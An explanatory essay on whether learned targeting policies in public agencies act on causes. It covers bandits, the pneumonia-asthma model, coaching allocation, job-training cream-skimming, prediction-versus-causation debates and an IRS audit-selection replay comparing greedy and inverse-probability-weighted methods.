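# Causal checks on learned policies in public administration

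## Learned policies in public agencies, and the difference between an indicator and a cause

A learned policy is a rule, fitted to data, that specifies which action to take for which person, case or place. Public agencies have adopted or considered such rules where they can act on only a few of many cases, such as when choosing which tax returns to audit, which jobseekers to coach, which patients to call or which streets to patrol. An analyst can use an agency's records to find features that past problem cases shared, then search for more cases with those features. However, a feature may indicate a problem without causing it, and the agency's action would not necessarily help a person at high risk.

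Austria developed a profiling tool for jobseekers that could guide how caseworkers ration places in employment programmes. American insurers and hospitals predict patients' future medical costs and offer extra support to those with the highest predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses both cases. Police forces have sent patrols to the neighbourhoods where software forecast the most crime. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits at most about one in a hundred individual returns, and researchers have modelled how it could keep adjusting which returns it audits based on what earlier audits brought in.

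The tax example is unusual because few systems keep learning from the results of their own choices. Most of the systems that agencies have used are fixed risk scores or fixed rules. A developer fits a model to old records, and the agency applies it unchanged until somebody refits it. According to Liu and colleagues, most of these systems rely on predictive risk models that developers judge by their accuracy, with no mechanism that holds anyone to account for better outcomes. More than 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk scores in pretrial decisions about defendants.

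### Bandits and reinforcement learning

The simplest algorithm that keeps learning is the bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A bandit repeatedly chooses among options, sees only the result of the option it chose, and adjusts. Each result is a number, called the reward, which the algorithm is designed to increase. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such algorithms in law and public policy, gives the example of a city that can inspect only some of its bridges, pipes and buildings each year. Each class of structure is an option, and the reward is the amount of needed repair that an inspection finds. "Regret" is the difference between the reward the city collected and what it would have collected with the best possible choices, so in this example it counts inspections of structures that did not need attention.

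If the algorithm also uses what the city knows about each structure, such as its age or its last inspection, it is a contextual bandit. Reinforcement learning goes further and learns a policy for a series of decisions in which each action can affect later situations. A repair this year changes the condition of the bridge next year, so the city would want a maintenance schedule that keeps costs low over many years, and that schedule may not include the visit that would be best for today alone. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents the contextual bandit as the special case with one step, where the action has no effect on the next state.

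All of these methods have to divide a budget between exploitation (acting where past results were best) and exploration (trying options whose results are uncertain). A tax agency that only exploits will miss a new tax shelter because it never audits the people who use it, while one that explores too much will waste audits on honest taxpayers.

Exploration is harder with people than with bridges or video games. Gazi and colleagues point out that an algorithm gets few chances to interact with any one person, that a bad trial may harm people or lead them to leave the programme, and that conditions change so much between deployments that designers have to rework the system. These difficulties partly explain why working examples are rare. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a 2025 review, found only a few studies that solved large problems in practice, and no public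 health strategy that relied on reinforcement learning alone.

The review's exception is Eva, a contextual bandit that Greece ran at all 40 of its points of entry in the summer of 2020 to decide which travellers to test for COVID-19. *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*, by Eva's designers Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, describes how it grouped passengers into types, such as everyone arriving from Madrid, estimated how common infection was in each type, and then directed the next tests. Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have.

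### Baseline risk, treatment effect and what the records contain

Statisticians separate "who is at risk" from "whom would we help" with the notion of potential outcomes. Take a person with known features X, and let Y be 1 if something bad happens to that person and 0 if it does not. There are two potential outcomes: Y(1), what happens if the agency acts, and Y(0), what happens if it does nothing. Nobody ever sees both for the same person. Two averages over people with the same features matter for a decision:

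- the baseline risk, E[Y(0)|X], is the chance of the bad outcome if the agency does nothing;
- the treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X], is the change in that chance which the action brings about.

An ordinary model fitted to records estimates neither of these. It estimates E[Y|X], the average outcome among people with features X under whatever the agency happened to do for them at the time. Liu and colleagues find that in practice agencies most often target people on this quantity. How far it lies from baseline risk follows from the definitions. With D = 1 for people who received the action,

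E[Y|X] = E[Y(0)|X] + P(D=1|X) × E[Y(1) − Y(0)|D=1, X].

A group's recorded risk is its baseline risk plus the share of its members who received help times the effect of that help on their risk. If nobody received help, the records show baseline risk. If an agency helped nearly everyone in the group effectively, the group looks safe in the records even if its baseline risk is high.

Comparing treated with untreated people in the records can mislead because of confounding, which is a difference between the two groups, other than the treatment, that also affects the outcome. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a New Zealand model of heart disease, which its developers fitted to more than 400,000 primary care patients. For a woman who smokes, has a given blood pressure and takes medication to lower it, the model predicts an 11% risk of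 cardiovascular disease within five years. If the entry for medication is changed to "no", the prediction falls to 8%, but this is no reason to stop her medication. Earlier spells of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, probably led doctors to prescribe the medication and also damaged the patients' health. Medication here is an indicator, a feature that is associated with an outcome whether or not changing it would change the outcome. Fitting the model only to people without medication would not help. The prediction for the woman would still be about 8%, because people whose doctors saw no need for medication differ from her in the same unrecorded way.

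A comparison within the records is sound only if two conditions hold. Among people with the same recorded features, who received the action must be as good as random (unconfoundedness), and some must have received it while others did not (overlap). A randomised trial secures both by design. In ordinary records, a caseworker's unrecorded impression of a person is enough to violate unconfoundedness.

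A separate problem is that Y may be a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal the agency cares about. The care programmes that rank patients by predicted cost use cost as a proxy for medical need, largely because hospitals collect data for billing. A model may predict the proxy perfectly and still rank people wrongly on the goal.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of misleading records comes from an American project of the 1990s that aimed to cut hospital costs by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models were successful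 by the usual standard of prediction, because fewer than 1.5% of the patients had died among the 30% of test patients that a model rated safest.

One of the methods produced rules that a doctor could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports a pattern it found in one of the project's datasets: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

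The formula above shows what happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home and that intensive care reduces this to 8%. Every patient in the database had received hospital care, so the records show 8%, below the average of 11%. A policy of sending low-risk patients home would therefore send asthmatics home, without the care that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on held-back patients cannot expose this error, because those patients received the same care in the same hospitals. The model predicts well who will die under current care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how likely that patient is to die if sent home.

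Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that using the models required assuming that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have provided the ideal data, but they rejected it as unethical. They suggested instead randomising which doctors received the model's advice and comparing how their patients fared. They thought high accuracy was probably necessary for a useful decision aid but not sufficient.

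The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, whose workings nobody could read. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The team still judged them too risky to use on patients. Caruana and colleagues write that the asthma error was easy to repair, but the team worried about similar errors that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially quick care and so looked safe. When the researchers fitted a newer, readable type of model to the old data, the asthma pattern came back. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, and the researchers suspected this was for the same reason.

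Their remedy is to let experts inspect the model and delete or redraw a suspicious term. This catches patterns that look odd to a doctor but would miss a distortion that looks plausible. Deleting the asthma term also does not reveal how dangerous it is to send an asthmatic home, because the database includes no patients treated at home. Better data systems have not removed the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues find it in QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Some people in the records stayed healthy because they later started taking statins, so a low score does not guarantee low risk without treatment.

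### One hundred coaching places

Even if the records were perfect and the agency knew everyone's baseline risk exactly, it could still choose the wrong people. In a hypothetical example, an employment office has 100 coaching places and three groups of 100 jobseekers each, and everyone within a group is alike.

| Group | Find a job without coaching | Find a job with coaching | Extra jobs if the group gets all 100 places | Rule that chooses the group |
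|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 22% | 2 | Highest baseline risk |
| B | 50% | 65% | 15 | Largest treatment effect |
| C | 90% | 91% | 1 | Bandit rewarded for jobs found after coaching |

If the office targets by risk, it gives the coaching places to group A, whose members have an 80% chance of staying out of work. Coaching does little for them, perhaps because they need child care or a work permit instead, and the office gains 2 jobs. It would gain 15 by targeting the people coaching helps most, who are in group B.

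The bandit does worst. It tries all three groups at first, and 22% of coached people in A find work, compared with 65% in B and 91% in C. Because it is designed to increase the number of jobs found after coaching, it moves its places to C, where 90 of the 100 people would have found a job anyway. Moving the places from C to B would add 14 jobs overall, even though the bandit would record 26 fewer successes. The algorithm is working as designed, and more data would only confirm that coached people in C find work most often. A lottery over all 300 people would produce 6 extra jobs on average, more than either the bandit or the risk score.

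Past coaching decisions could make the office's records even more misleading. If caseworkers had coached only group C, 91% of coached people would have found jobs, against 35% of uncoached people. Coaching would seem to add 56 percentage points, though its true effect in that group is 1 point. If they had coached only group A, the comparison would be 22% against 70%, and coaching would seem to subtract 48 points, though its true effect there is a gain of 2 points.

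The bandit has no data on the people it doesn't coach. If the office kept a holdout, a randomly chosen share of each group that receives no coaching, it could set the reward to the difference in success rates between coached and uncoached people, and the bandit would then favor group B. However, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the conventional 5% significance level, the office would need about 170 coached and 170 uncoached people from group B, and about 6,500 of each from group A. Estimating effects takes much more data than estimating success rates, which is one reason agencies select people by risk instead.

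An agency may also have a principled reason to choose group A. Liu and colleagues accept that helping the worst-off first may fit common ideas of need or desert, and ask only that the agency make the choice openly. In this example, choosing group A results in 13 fewer jobs. An office may decide that the priority justifies this loss, but a risk score alone will not show how large the loss is.

### The argument of "Beyond Ads"

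The question of whether learned policies in government act on causes comes largely from *Beyond Ads*, by Peter Henderson, Ben Chugg, Brandon Anderson and Daniel Ho of Stanford University. The abstract of the first version, written for a 2021 workshop, warned that getting these systems to learn "rational, causal decision-making policies can be difficult and requires great care". The full paper, published in 2022, warns against the "advertisement fallacy" of applying methods that worked in online advertising to government services without modification. It adds that agencies also commit this fallacy when they buy algorithms off the shelf.

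The coaching example suggests why advertising is a poor guide for public agencies. Nobody can click on an advertisement they were never shown, so the outcome without the action is zero and the click rate equals the treatment effect. But some jobseekers find work without coaching, and a reward that doesn't account for this counts their success as an effect of the programme.

Henderson and colleagues list further differences. An advertiser sees the click within seconds, while an anti-corruption audit of a Brazilian local government can take years, so the auditors must choose the next batch before they have results from the last one. The IRS must recover money and also estimate how much tax goes unpaid across the whole population, and a policy that audits only the most likely evaders is bad for making that estimate. The results may also be unreliable, because two health inspectors can give the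 same restaurant drastically different scores.

The paper's case for causal reasoning is partly legal. American courts can set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", and on one reading this forbids decisions based on spurious correlations, even those that predict well. The paper cites the pneumonia model as a warning, but its main example is a system that flags disability claims likely to be approved so that staff can process them quickly. The concern in that example is whether the model relies on legitimate reasons. Whether an action changes an outcome is a separate question, and a model could meet one standard without meeting the other. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trial of its own. It does describe one advantage of algorithms that explore, which is that the random part of their choices can let an agency measure what its interventions achieve.

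Taken together, these cases leave four questions that evidence for a learned policy has to answer.

1. Does the action change the outcome for those chosen? Some American courts use the same prediction, that a defendant will miss a court date, both to detain people and to assign them to supervised release. The prediction may be accurate and still leave open whether supervision gets anyone to court.

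2. Does the reward measure the goal? Medical cost is not need, and a job found after coaching is not a job found because of it.

3. Did past decisions distort the data? Besides the pneumonia problem there is that of selective labels, outcomes that an agency records only for the cases it chose to act on. If police record more crime where they patrol, and the forecasts learn from those records, patrols can return to the same neighbourhoods again and again whatever the true crime rates are. This is a feedback loop, in which a policy's own choices produce the data that confirm them.

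4. Will the pattern hold once people respond? Henderson and colleagues imagine a group of similar firms that pool their money to fight every audit. After enough fruitless cases the algorithm turns its attention elsewhere, and nobody audits the group again.

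## When a good prediction is enough for a decision

"Acting on causes" can mean that the features a policy uses cause the outcome, or that the action it chooses changes the outcome. A policy can meet the second condition without meeting the first. Suppose a court sends text-message reminders to defendants who have missed court dates before. An earlier absence does not cause the next one. Both may come from shift work or an unstable address, and erasing the record would bring nobody to court. But *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which reminders reduced failures to appear. If they work for people with earlier absences, the policy succeeds even though the only feature it uses predicts absences without causing them.

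A model can also predict well from a real cause and still not show whether an intervention would work. Wang and colleagues imagine a student who is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city. A model that used the planned move would predict well, but tutoring would not keep the student enrolled.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) argues that some decisions need no estimate of an action's effect. It compares a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The first needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, but the second needs to know only the chance of rain, because an umbrella has no effect on the weather.

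They write the payoff as π(X₀, Y), where X₀ is the action and Y the outcome, and split the value of a change in the action into two terms:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the value of the action at a given outcome. An umbrella is worth a lot in rain and nothing in sunshine, so this term requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the change in the outcome that the action causes, multiplied by the value of that change, so it requires a causal estimate. This term is zero for the umbrella, which does not affect the weather, and the first term is zero for the rain dance, which is useful only if it brings rain. Where only the first term matters, the model just needs a small prediction error, and its coefficients need no causal meaning.

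For a yes-or-no action, the same split follows from potential outcomes. The gain from acting on one person is π(1, Y(1)) − π(0, Y(0)), which equals

[π(1, Y(0)) − π(0, Y(0))] + [π(1, Y(1)) − π(1, Y(0))].

The first bracketed term depends only on what would happen without the action, while the second depends on the treatment effect and is zero if the action does not change the outcome.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon after the operation goes through it without benefiting. The researchers fitted a model to 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables, mostly from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24% of the tenth of patients the model rated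 riskiest. The researchers estimated that giving this group's operations to eligible patients of middling risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may have caused some of them, so including them would have meant the problem was no longer purely one of prediction.

The split gives different answers for four common government decisions.

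Deciding whether to audit a tax return is similar to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on whether it rains. The taxpayer has already filed the return, so an audit cannot change how much tax it leaves out, and the agency gains the tax it recovers minus the cost of the audit. A good prediction of the unpaid amount is therefore enough to choose which returns to audit, unless the agency also counts deterrence, the effect of audits on what people report later. Making a good prediction is still hard because the agency learns the true amount only for returns it has audited, a problem known as selective labels.

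Any overpayment on a benefit claim exists before an official opens the file, but the check itself can delay a payment or lead an entitled person to give up the claim. A score for the likelihood of error does not measure these effects.

For a health call, the first bracket is minus the cost of the call. The call benefits a patient only if it changes something, such as whether they keep taking their medication. The decision to call is therefore like the rain dance example, and a list of the patients most likely to stop their medication does not show which of them a call would help.

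The value of a police patrol can depend both on where incidents will happen and on how the patrol affects crime. If the police want to reach the next incident quickly, a forecast of where it will happen is useful even if patrols prevent nothing. If they want less crime, they need to know how much a patrol reduces crime on the street it covers and how much crime it moves to nearby streets.

Prediction can also be enough when the action changes the outcome, provided the agency already knows by how much. Kleinberg and colleagues give pretrial detention as one example. A defendant in jail cannot skip a court date, so Y(1) is close to zero for everyone. The treatment effect is therefore the baseline risk with its sign reversed, and ranking defendants by risk also ranks them by the size of the effect.

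Their list also includes finding the highest-risk young people for a support programme. This is a different kind of problem, because no programme cuts every young person's risk to zero and, as with coaching, those at highest risk may respond least. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) gives the general rule that a planner who can serve only a fixed share of people should predict each person's expected improvement in welfare and serve those with the highest. In the audit, the planner can calculate the benefit from the predicted outcome with simple arithmetic, but in the youth programme somebody has to estimate it.

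### The case against prediction problems

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that even pretrial release is not a forecasting task. A judge decides whether to release someone and under what conditions, and each choice affects what the person does next. The paper cites research in which high bail, which often leads to detention, increased reoffending in the long run. Detention may prevent a missed court date this month but contribute to a crime in three years, so the assumption that its effect is known holds only if the court ignores what happens after the trial.

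They also object to how a focus on prediction affects the choice of features. In the 1970s American courts and prisons moved to statistical tools built on fixed facts such as age and criminal record, which predicted well. Later tools added employment and drug use, which predicted less well but might be changed by a programme. A score made of fixed facts can support a decision to keep someone in jail but gives little guidance on what would make release safer.

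Adding changeable features does not solve this, because a changeable feature may still predict the outcome without causing it. Barabas and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which heavy policing causes both more re-arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts re-arrest, so a tool may list it as a need to treat. Therapy for resentment would not change the policing, so it would not reduce re-arrests. Mistaking a predictor for a cause does practical harm here because it leads staff to choose an action that cannot work. Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to suggest possible causes, then testing interventions on them, by randomised experiment where possible.

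Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 and studied eight closely, including tools for bail, child protection and hiring. They report that finding the best intervention required causal modelling in every problem they encountered, and conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it.

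They also dispute the joint-replacement example. Patients with the same risk of death may gain very different amounts from a new knee, and the model doesn't account for this. Avoiding one futile operation would also mean postponing surgery for nearly four patients who would have lived.

Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated the first point. They checked whether the riskiest patients had more visits for joint pain, more physical therapy or more injections, any of which might mean they stood to gain more from surgery, and found no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but such records measure how much treatment people sought and only indirectly how much surgery would help them. Wang and colleagues accept that their objection is weaker if the model only moves surgery away from the riskiest 1%.

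The two sides are closer on method than their titles suggest. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied judges' bail decisions and estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime in every category while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. They add that such gains depend on conditions much like those a critic could ask for: a clear link between prediction and decision, a full account of the payoffs, and unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions.

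The disagreement is also limited in scope. *Against Predictive Optimization* defines its subject as predictions of future outcomes for individuals. It explicitly excludes software that sends patrols to areas, and an audit model that estimates an error on a return already filed would seem to fall outside the definition too. The paper's claim that causal modelling is always needed is therefore strongest for bail, coaching and health programmes, and weakest for finding errors that already exist. An agency that wants to rely on prediction alone should have to show that its action doesn't change the predicted outcome, or that it knows the action's effect from other evidence. If it can show neither, it can run a trial to compare targeting by risk with targeting by benefit.

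### Job-training offices and placement rates

American job-training offices were paid in a way that had the same flaw as the coaching bandit's reward, long before anyone proposed a bandit for them. *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, a study of admission to training under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, explains that local centres received money according to how many trainees had jobs when they finished and what wages they earned. The law was meant to increase employment and earnings, but the payments depended on their level after training, regardless of how much the training had contributed.

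Critics expected centres to "cream-skim", or admit applicants who would probably find work anyway. In Tennessee, 71% of trainees found jobs. *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates* (Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, 1993) estimated that the rate would have been about 62% if the centres had drawn trainees at random from everyone eligible. The centres mostly passed over people with little education or poor health. If they had trained only high-school dropouts, their success rate would have fallen by nearly a quarter, so a centre that served people with large barriers to work would have looked bad. The nine-point gap alone does not prove that the payments were responsible, since applicants also differ from people who do not apply.

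*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) provides better evidence on the incentive, finding that centres did respond to the standards. A later book by Heckman and colleagues cites work showing that agencies' decisions about enrolment, placement and when to record a trainee as having left were consistent with maximising their measured performance.

The 2002 study also found that the short-run measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the programme's long-run effects. One possible reason, which Heckman and colleagues give in the book, is that encouraging people to go back to school may lower their employment at first but raise their earnings later.

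The same study found that cream-skimming made little difference to efficiency. This could happen if a person's chance of finding work barely predicts how much training would help them, because choosing the most employable applicants would then produce about the same total benefit as choosing at random. But centres that selected for a high placement rate still missed whatever they could have gained by finding the people whom training helped most, and people with poor health or schooling lost places.

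### What causal features are still good for

Even if a policy can work with features that are only indicators, an agency still has grounds to ask which features are causes. People may game the indicators, conditions may change, and the agency owes people reasons for its decisions about them.

People can change an indicator without changing the outcome it is used to predict. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues note in *Bridging the gap* that this usually makes a model less accurate, and that in enforcement some of those under scrutiny will adapt to avoid detection. Wang and colleagues mention borrowers who open store credit cards to raise their credit scores, which does not make them better able to repay. If a feature causes the outcome, changing it also changes the outcome, so the agency has less reason to worry about such behavior.

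Indicators also depend on their connection to the outcome, which can change. A model of unemployment fitted to an old labour market may fail in a new one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem about how well a decision maker can do without knowing causes. Their agent sees some facts about its environment, chooses an action, and receives a payoff that depends on both. A shift is an outside change to the environment, such as fixing one variable at a new value, or a random mixture of such changes. If the agent is told which shift has occurred, and its expected payoff stays within a small amount δ of the best possible under every shift, then its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the payoff. The model becomes exact as δ goes to zero.

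The proof works by varying the mixture of shifts the agent faces and noting where its best action changes. Those switching points reveal the probabilities and the direction of the causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones. It requires that at least some shifts change the best action and that the action not affect the environment, as in Kleinberg's example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The researchers expect the theorem to extend to other decisions.

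In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where patients have already received a treatment. The doctor must judge their risks without time to relearn by trial and error. To do this well for any treatment, the doctor must know how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

The theorem does not imply that an agency's policy needs a causal model to be good. An audit rule that works in one country this year, and that the agency refits next year, has been exposed to only a few of the shifts the theorem requires. An agency that wants a robust policy may also be unable to get one because, as Richens and Everitt point out, no agent can learn the causal structure from training data that cannot identify it.

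Later work covers actions that do change the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can reach many different goals, each requiring up to n steps in sequence, with a failure rate δ relative to the best possible agent. From its choices one can recover the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

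√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an even chance and an agent with no excess failures, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 but can be as large as 0.71 when n is 2. If the agent must reach its goals with its next action, even perfect choices provably put no useful limit on these probabilities. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends the result to agents that do well on average, with the same exception. Most agency policies choose one action for one result, so even a strong record would not show that the policy contains an accurate model of what its actions do.

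Finally, features matter because people may be entitled to a justification. Wang and colleagues observe that someone denied surgery because of a model's score can hardly contest it when the score is built from 3,305 variables. American law may demand more of agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act's "arbitrary and capricious" standard, as the Supreme Court applied it in *State Farm* (1983), an agency must have considered the relevant factors and reached a reasoned decision. Henderson and colleagues apply this standard to the disability-claims system by asking whether the model used forbidden factors, whether it used the required ones, and whether it reached a reasoned decision. Deleting a forbidden feature may not be enough, because other features can serve as proxies for it.

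*State Farm* requires a rational connection between the facts and the agency's choice, and lawyers can disagree about whether a well-tested correlation found by an algorithm provides one. The regulation behind the disability system requires only a "high degree of probability" that the person is disabled, which an accurate prediction could satisfy. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they may not review an agency's refusal to enforce, so some choices about whom to pursue may never come before a judge.

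Judges who adopt the reading that rules out spurious correlations could strike down the reminder policy, because an old absence does not cause a new one. They could also approve a coaching programme that selected people by the true causes of their unemployment, even if it helped none of them.

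## Tests on past tax records and in simulated policing

Researchers can use old tax returns to test a policy for choosing audits, because an audit cannot change a return already filed. But they need to know what an audit of each return would have found, and they usually don't, a problem called selective labels. The IRS selects most of the returns it audits because they look suspicious, so a model fitted to the results cannot show whether the agency was right not to audit the others.

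The IRS has one source of data without this problem. Each year it randomly selects about 15,000 returns, within groups based on income and tax credits, and examiners check them almost line by line. The agency uses these research audits to estimate the tax gap (the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay) and to fit the score that helps it choose returns for ordinary audits.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used the research audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether a single bandit could serve the purposes of both kinds of audit. The bandit would have to recover as much unpaid tax as possible and also give an unbiased estimate of the average underpayment, meaning one that is correct on average over many repetitions. Some of the researchers work at the IRS, and several also wrote *Beyond Ads*.

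### Weighting audits by their chance of selection

A small example shows how sharply the two aims can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people file returns. Of these, 100 are high-risk, with an average adjustment of $4,000, and the agency audits each with probability 0.5. The other 900 are low-risk, with an average adjustment of $200, and the agency audits each with probability 0.02. It can expect to audit 50 high-risk and 18 low-risk returns, and the plain mean over these 68 is

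(50 × 4,000 + 18 × 200) / 68 ≈ $2,994.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the probability that the agency would audit that return. Each audited high-risk return then counts for 2 returns, and each audited low-risk return counts for 50:

(50 × 4,000 / 0.5 + 18 × 200 / 0.02) / 1,000 = $580.

This matches the true average, (100 × 4,000 + 900 × 200) / 1,000.

The correction works only if every return had some chance of being audited and the agency knows that chance. If the agency never audits low-risk returns, weighting cannot recover what it would have found on them. Small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If one of the 18 low-risk audits found $10,000, that return alone would add $500 to the estimated average.

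Weighting also cannot correct errors in the audits themselves, because even the research audits miss some of what people owe. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, reports that the IRS's estimate of underreporting rises from $145 billion to $278 billion when it includes tax that examiners fail to detect.

### Replaying nine years of audits

For each year of the replay, the algorithm had access to 500 features for each of more than 10,000 returns, including every amount the taxpayer had reported, and could choose 600 returns to audit. It then received the adjustments that examiners had actually made. The researchers set negative adjustments to zero, so the algorithm got no reward for finding an overpayment, and they capped the largest 1% of adjustments. Results arrived late, so the choices for 2008 used only results from 2006, and the algorithm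 chose at random for the first two years. The researchers ran each method 20 times, using a different random 80% of the returns each time.

Every method predicted each return's adjustment with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The methods differed in how they used those predictions to choose which returns to audit.

Greedy selection takes the 600 highest predictions. A variant picks about a tenth of its audits at random and is greedy with the rest.

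Optimistic selection scores each return by adding an uncertainty bonus to the trees' average prediction. The bonus is a multiple of the variance among their predictions. It then chooses the 600 returns with the highest scores. Auditing a return may improve the model if the trees' predictions for it differ widely.

With both methods, the estimate of average underpayment comes from the model, which predicts an adjustment for every return, audited or not.

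The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), combines greedy choices with a lottery whose odds are known:

1. The algorithm audits the returns with the highest predictions outright. In the two versions the researchers highlight, these take up 80% of the budget, or 480 audits.
2. It rescales the remaining predictions with a function that preserves their order. A setting called α controls how strongly the lottery favours high predictions. Near zero, every return has almost the same chance.
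3. It groups returns with similar rescaled predictions into bins and gives each bin a probability in proportion to its average. A minimum probability keeps the lowest bins in play.
4. For each of the other 120 audits, it draws a bin using these probabilities, then draws a return at random from that bin.

If a bin has probability π and contains N returns, each of its returns has a 120π/N chance of selection. ABS divides each lottery result by that chance and gives the returns it chose outright a weight of one.

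| Selection method | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Typical error in one year's estimate | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 20.9% | 38.6% |
| ABS, set for more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Greedy with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| ABS, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
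| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

Every method that used predictions recovered more than three times as much tax as random selection. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the study does not show that greedy selection recovers more than ABS. The predictions also reduced the share of "no-change" audits, which burden people who did nothing wrong. An audit counts as no-change in the study if it finds less than $200.

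The estimates of unpaid tax differ much more. Greedy selection had a bias of 16.4%, because its model was trained mostly on returns already predicted to understate tax. ABS almost eliminated the bias, but its estimate for any single year was typically off by 27% to 34%. Greedy selection with some random audits was typically off by 10.5%, less than a fully random sample of the same size. Henderson and colleagues still consider this mixed method unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small. An agency that publishes a yearly figure might reasonably prefer the mixed method for its smaller error, while one that must defend its method as statistically valid would favour ABS.

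Pure greedy selection did well partly because it explored by accident. The model's errors and the changing mix of returns led it to audit many returns that turned out to be ordinary. The researchers warn that this may not happen in a larger population. The replay audited about one in 19 returns, while the IRS audits at most about one in 100.

Random selection is also a weak benchmark, since the IRS does not choose its ordinary audits at random. Parts of the score it uses to choose them are confidential, so the researchers built a rough imitation using an older statistical method that predicts whether an adjustment will exceed $200. The random forest recovered significantly more than this imitation. It recovered between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less when they fitted it only to the randomly chosen audits. This suggests that the IRS could gain by also learning from its ordinary audits if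 it corrects for how it chose them.

The better methods also audited richer people. For each method, the researchers calculated the average income of the audited taxpayers each year and added up the yearly averages. The total was $1.8 million to $9.4 million higher for greedy selection with the random forest than for greedy selection with the imitation of the current score. Optimistic selection raised the total by another $1.2 million to $5.8 million without recovering more tax. The model's errors are larger at high incomes, so the bonus for uncertainty kept directing audits to high earners.

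### What taxpayers do after an audit

In the replay, people filed the same returns in 2010 no matter whom the algorithm had audited in 2008. Real taxpayers may report more after an audit, or less if they conclude that nobody is checking returns like theirs.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated part of this response. They estimated that each dollar spent auditing returns for 2010 to 2014 initially brought in $2.17 on average, and about $3.20 for taxpayers between the 99th and 99.9th income percentiles. They then used randomly selected audits to measure how an audit affects what the same person pays in later years. They found that this deterrence effect yields at least three times as much revenue as the audit itself. With deterrence included, an extra dollar spent auditing people above the 90th percentile returns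 more than $12, compared with $5 for those below the median.

If most of the revenue comes from changes in taxpayers' behaviour, prediction alone is not enough to choose an audit, because the agency also needs to know what each audit causes. Suppose one audit would recover $4,000 and change nothing afterwards, while another would recover $2,500 now and $7,500 over the following years. All the methods tested on past tax records would have ranked the first audit higher.

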